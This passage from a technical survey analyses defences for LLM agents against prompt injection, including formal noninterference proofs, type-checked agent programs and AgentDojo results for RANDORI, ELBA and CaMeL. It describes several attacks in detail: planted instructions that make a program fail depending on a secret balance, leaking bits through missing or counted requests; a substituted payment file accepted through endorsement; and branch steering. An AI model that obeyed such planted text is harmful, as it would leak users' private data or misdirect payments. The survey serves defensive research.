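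Garby and colleagues first tried comparing only the runs that finish, but found that this gives the wrong definition. In the allowed case, for example, "Friday" has a probability of 60% at one balance and 100% at the other among runs that finish, although the program's only fault is that it sometimes fails.

The proof constructs $\omega$ from a modified way of running programs, which skips any computation whose label rises above what the observer may see and substitutes an empty value. The modified version never reads hidden data, so it gives the same probabilities for both inputs. Because it skips computations that might have failed, it finishes at least as often as the real program, and its probabilities are at least as large as those of both real runs.

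#### How much a failure can reveal

The theorem also limits how far apart the results can be. Let $d_0$ and $d_1$ be the probabilities that the two runs don't finish. The statistical distance between the results is at most the average of the two:

$$\Delta(\mu_0,\mu_1) = \frac12\sum_q |\mu_0(q)-\mu_1(q)| \;\le\; \frac{d_0+d_1}{2}$$

This follows because $\omega$ is at least as large as both $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ for each result, so the two differ by at most $(\omega-\mu_0)+(\omega-\mu_1)$. Summed over all results, these gaps are at most $d_0+d_1$.

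In the extreme case, one run always finishes with the same result and the other never finishes. The distance is then $\frac12 \times |1-0| = \frac12$, and the bound is $\frac{0+1}{2} = \frac12$, so the bound can't be tighter.

A supplier who notices that an expected request hasn't arrived can tell these two runs apart every time, even though the distance between them is only ½. The formula gives ½ because it doesn't count "didn't finish" as a result. Counting it adds $\frac12|d_0-d_1|$, which makes the distance 1 in this case. The bound then becomes the larger of $d_0$ and $d_1$ instead of their average.

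If a program fails at most 2% of the time whatever the balance is, the balance can change the probability of any final observation by at most two percentage points. The bound gives no protection against an attacker who can make the program fail at will, as the supplier can with its malformed value. One of the two failure probabilities is then 1, so the bound allows a change of any size.

### What the Lean proof covers

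Garby and colleagues wrote the definitions, proofs and interpreter in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. They also proved that running the interpreter with randomly drawn model replies produces exactly the probabilities in the theorem. The theorem therefore applies to the program that runs the agent, and they believe this is a first for agent software.

The theorem holds for every program in the language, including programs that a model writes during a run, and for any content in a malicious reply. A second version covers endorsement, in which a program relabels untrusted data as trusted. Endorsement weakens the protection against outside influence, but the guarantee for secrets still holds. Code running under an untrusted program-counter label can't use endorsement to make anything trusted.

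The proof leaves out several parts of a working agent:

- The call to the model's server is outside the verified code. The correctness proof for the interpreter treats each reply as an independent random draw that depends only on the conversation.
- Developers have to label data sources correctly and put the right checks in the tools.
- A layer of Python connects the interpreter to the AgentDojo benchmark.
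- The theorem compares only final results, and treats a run that ends in an error like one that never ends.

The last of these matters most for side channels. In LLMbda, a tool is a function that takes a record of the outside world and returns an updated one. That record could include a log of web requests, so the theorem covers a loop count if the program finishes. But a real program sends its web requests while it is running. If it sends 700 and then fails, it has no final result, and the theorem doesn't restrict what those requests revealed. Garby and colleagues acknowledge that they need a better model of how programs interact with external tools.

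The proofs also don't cover running time. The interpreter has a step budget, called fuel, but they depend only on whether some amount of fuel would be enough for the program to finish. A real agent has a fixed budget, so a secret that makes a program slower can also make it fail.

LLMbda also has no general way to catch errors. If the interpreter can't parse a model's reply, the program gets a record that marks the failure, and a small library returns similar records for a few other operations. Most runtime errors still end the run. LLMbda therefore handles the one-bit failure channel less well than any other channel in this report, although delayed exceptions are a known way to narrow it.

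### Type errors before execution

Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026), in *Language-Based Agent Control*, use an existing language instead of designing a new one. In their system, ELBA, a model writes a Haskell program that the type checker must accept before it runs. Haskell types describe what a program may do as well as what data it handles. For example, if a developer asks for a program that returns a whole number, the checker rejects one that also tries to delete files.

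ELBA sends type errors back to the model and asks for a corrected program, but it never retries after a runtime error. A program rejected for a type error hasn't called any tools, so its failure can't depend on what those tools would have returned. In the researchers' tests on AgentDojo, retries averaged 0.13 per run, and only 7 of 2,688 runs used all the retries allowed.

The retry logic is part of the Haskell program. Zhou and colleagues regard this as essential, because a policy that covers only the generated code does not cover what the surrounding software does with the results. They prove that any property Haskell guarantees for every well-typed program also holds for programs that call agents, as long as the system checks each generated program before running it. The proof replaces each agent call with an ordinary function that gets a program from the model, checks its type and runs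 it.

This guarantee can't be stronger than the property it starts from. For information flow, ELBA uses LIO, which is termination-insensitive and checks labels only while the program runs. The proof also represents behaviour as a sequence of tool calls without times.

#### When a type error contains an attacker's words

A type error quotes the program's text and the names of types, not the data the program would have processed. If the model wrote the program from the user's request alone, the error contains nothing from an outsider.

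But ELBA's programs can call subagents, passing data to them in the prompt. If a subagent reads the supplier's email and copies a sentence from it into a program that doesn't type-check, the compiler may quote that sentence in its error message. The message goes back to the same subagent, which has already read the email, so this adds no exposure. Exposure would increase if a developer sent the error to the parent agent or to a shared log that another model reads.

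Names are another possible route. If a developer automatically generates the Haskell definitions from a third party's tool descriptions or a database's column names, whoever chose those names can put words into a type error.

A type error can also leak a bit without carrying any text. Suppose a subagent receives both the balance and the supplier's email, and a planted instruction tells it to write invalid code whenever the balance is above 511. The type error occurs before the subagent's program runs, but the parent program is already running and may have made requests that the supplier can see. After too many failed attempts, ELBA throws a runtime error. If the runtime error ends the whole run, the supplier receives no further requests.

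The formal version handles this case better than the software does. An agent that can't produce a valid program returns "nothing", an ordinary value that the calling program has to deal with, so the failure can carry a label like any other result, much as a not-a-value does. Each retry still takes another model call, which could delay the parent's next request by several seconds.

### A language with bounded loops and no exceptions

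Tallam and Miller propose replacing CaMeL's restricted Python with a smaller language that has bounded loops, simple conditionals and no exceptions that redirect the program. Functions couldn't take other functions as arguments, programs couldn't inspect or rewrite themselves, and the type system would include labels. They argue that these restrictions would make it practical to prove noninterference, and even constant running time.

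The language hasn't been built or tested, but its restrictions make sense. Using error records instead of exceptions lets program-counter labels track failures. If every loop has a limit and no function can call itself, a checker can follow each path before the program runs.

The language wouldn't close the channels by itself. A bounded loop still reveals its iteration count, and a program without exceptions can still run out of memory or exceed its time limit. The proposal also doesn't cover the retry loop, which could pass on an error record as easily as an exception.

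One of their interim fixes for CaMeL is to have the interpreter block tool calls that change something, or ask the user to confirm them, when a secret determines how many times a loop runs. The fix could miss their own example of a leaking loop, which fetches a web address, because many developers would classify a fetch as read-only. To close this gap, the interpreter would have to treat every call that an outsider can observe as a sink, whether or not it changes anything.

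*SPA* comes close to a working version of such a language. Its plans have only six kinds of step, its loops iterate over existing collections, and a checker examines both branches of every condition before anything runs. However, any failure during a run ends the request. Adding error records would let the rest of the plan continue, which would remove much of *SPA*'s remaining one-bit leak.

*SPA*'s tests also indicate roughly how often a model fails to write a valid program in a restricted language. With the label checks off, about 81% of plans that used the installed tools reached execution, so roughly one in five failed before it started. The tests gave a small model, GPT-5.4 nano, only one attempt. A stronger model, or a retry limited to format errors, would probably do better. With the label checks on, only about 37% of plans reached execution. The checks rejected about 53%, many more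 than failed because of the unfamiliar language.

### RANDORI and CaMeL on banking tasks

Garby and colleagues ran RANDORI and CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each. RANDORI's label checks were always on. The table gives the number of successful runs out of 48 with no attack present:

| Model | RANDORI | RANDORI without endorsement | CaMeL, policies off | CaMeL, policies on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
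| GPT-5.2 | 36 | – | 32 | 18 |
| Qwen3.7-plus | 36 | 30 | – | – |
| MiMo-v2.5 | 31 | 26 | 34 | 18 |

RANDORI completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did without policies and roughly twice as many as CaMeL did with them. With only 16 different tasks, the confidence intervals extend about 20 percentage points in either direction, so the smaller differences are weak evidence.

When CaMeL's policies are on, the comparison is also slightly uneven because RANDORI implements only some of those policies, in a slightly looser form, and its planning model may endorse untrusted data when a task requires it. Endorsement accounts for part of the gap, but without it RANDORI still completed 26 runs on MiMo-v2.5, compared with CaMeL's 18. The looser policies may explain some of the remaining difference.

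#### The two successful attacks

RANDORI resisted attack in all but 2 of 1,296 runs. Both failures involved GPT-5.2 and the same combination of task and attack. The user asks the agent to read a file and make the payment it describes, and the attacker replaces the file with a different payment request. The planning model wrote a program that endorsed the file's contents, so the check accepted the attacker's account number. Labels cannot distinguish a real bill from a false one if the user has told the agent to trust the file.

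Garby and colleagues report that removing endorsement blocks this attack. They published results without endorsement only for the other two models, which had resisted the attack even with endorsement. The conclusion still follows from the rules, because the payment tool rejects an untrusted recipient.

The total of 1,296 runs overstates how heavily the defence was tested. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attacker needs a tool that the program would never call, so separating planning from data is enough to stop the attack. The other 47 combinations account for 423 of the runs, including the two in which the attack succeeded.

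CaMeL without policies failed twice in combinations that should have been safe, through an extreme form of branch steering. The user had asked the agent to follow a file's instructions exactly, and the planning model wrote a loop with a branch for each tool. The attacker's file could then select any tool by choosing a branch, without adding anything to the program.

### ELBA and CaMeL on Slack tasks

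Zhou and colleagues compared ELBA with CaMeL on AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks, which involve messages, channels and web pages. With no attack present, the systems completed:

| Model | ELBA, policies on | CaMeL, policies on | ELBA, policies off | CaMeL, policies off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 10 | 5 | 18 | 15 |
| Opus 4.8 | 9 | 6 | 16 | 16 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10 | 5 | 16 | 17 |
| Sonnet 5 | 8 | 4 | 14 | 13 |

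Strict policies reduced performance in both systems. With policies on, ELBA did better than CaMeL, partly because its agents can read data before deciding what to do next, while CaMeL has to write the whole program in advance. The extra model calls made ELBA about three times slower. The two systems also enforce different policies, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the design.

Both systems resisted all the standard attacks even with policies off, so those attacks couldn't show whether the policies improved security. Zhou and colleagues therefore simulated the worst case for ELBA by removing the real task from a subagent's prompt whenever its input contained the benchmark's planted instruction. The subagent then received only the attacker's text.

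With policies on, ELBA resisted all 735 attacks on each of the four models. Without them, 16–42% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the model. This result is better evidence for the label checks than RANDORI's score, because it doesn't depend on the model ignoring the attack. The policies also reduced the share of user tasks completed under attack from 67–76% to 40–48%.

### Whether the tests could detect a side channel

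None of these tests measures what an outsider could learn from errors, counts or running time. AgentDojo checks whether the agent completed the user's task and whether the attacker achieved a particular goal, such as a payment. None of its attackers reads a server log, compares runs with different balances or chooses a new threshold after each run. Zhou and colleagues recorded retries and running times only as overhead and did not test whether they varied with a secret.

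In 29 of Zhou and colleagues' 2,940 worst-case runs with policies on, the benchmark reported a successful attack because the agent had visited a fixed web address. They reviewed these runs and found no violation, since the address contained no private data. Their policies would have refused the visit if the agent had already read something sensitive, because the request itself could then reveal information. In these runs, the visit could still show whoever ran the site that an agent had processed the planted text, and when.

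AgentDojo's scoring could count a successful side-channel attack as a successful defence. If a planted instruction makes a program fail whenever the balance is above 511, the supplier learns one bit about the balance from the missing request. AgentDojo would record the task as unfinished and the attack as resisted, because no forbidden payment was made.
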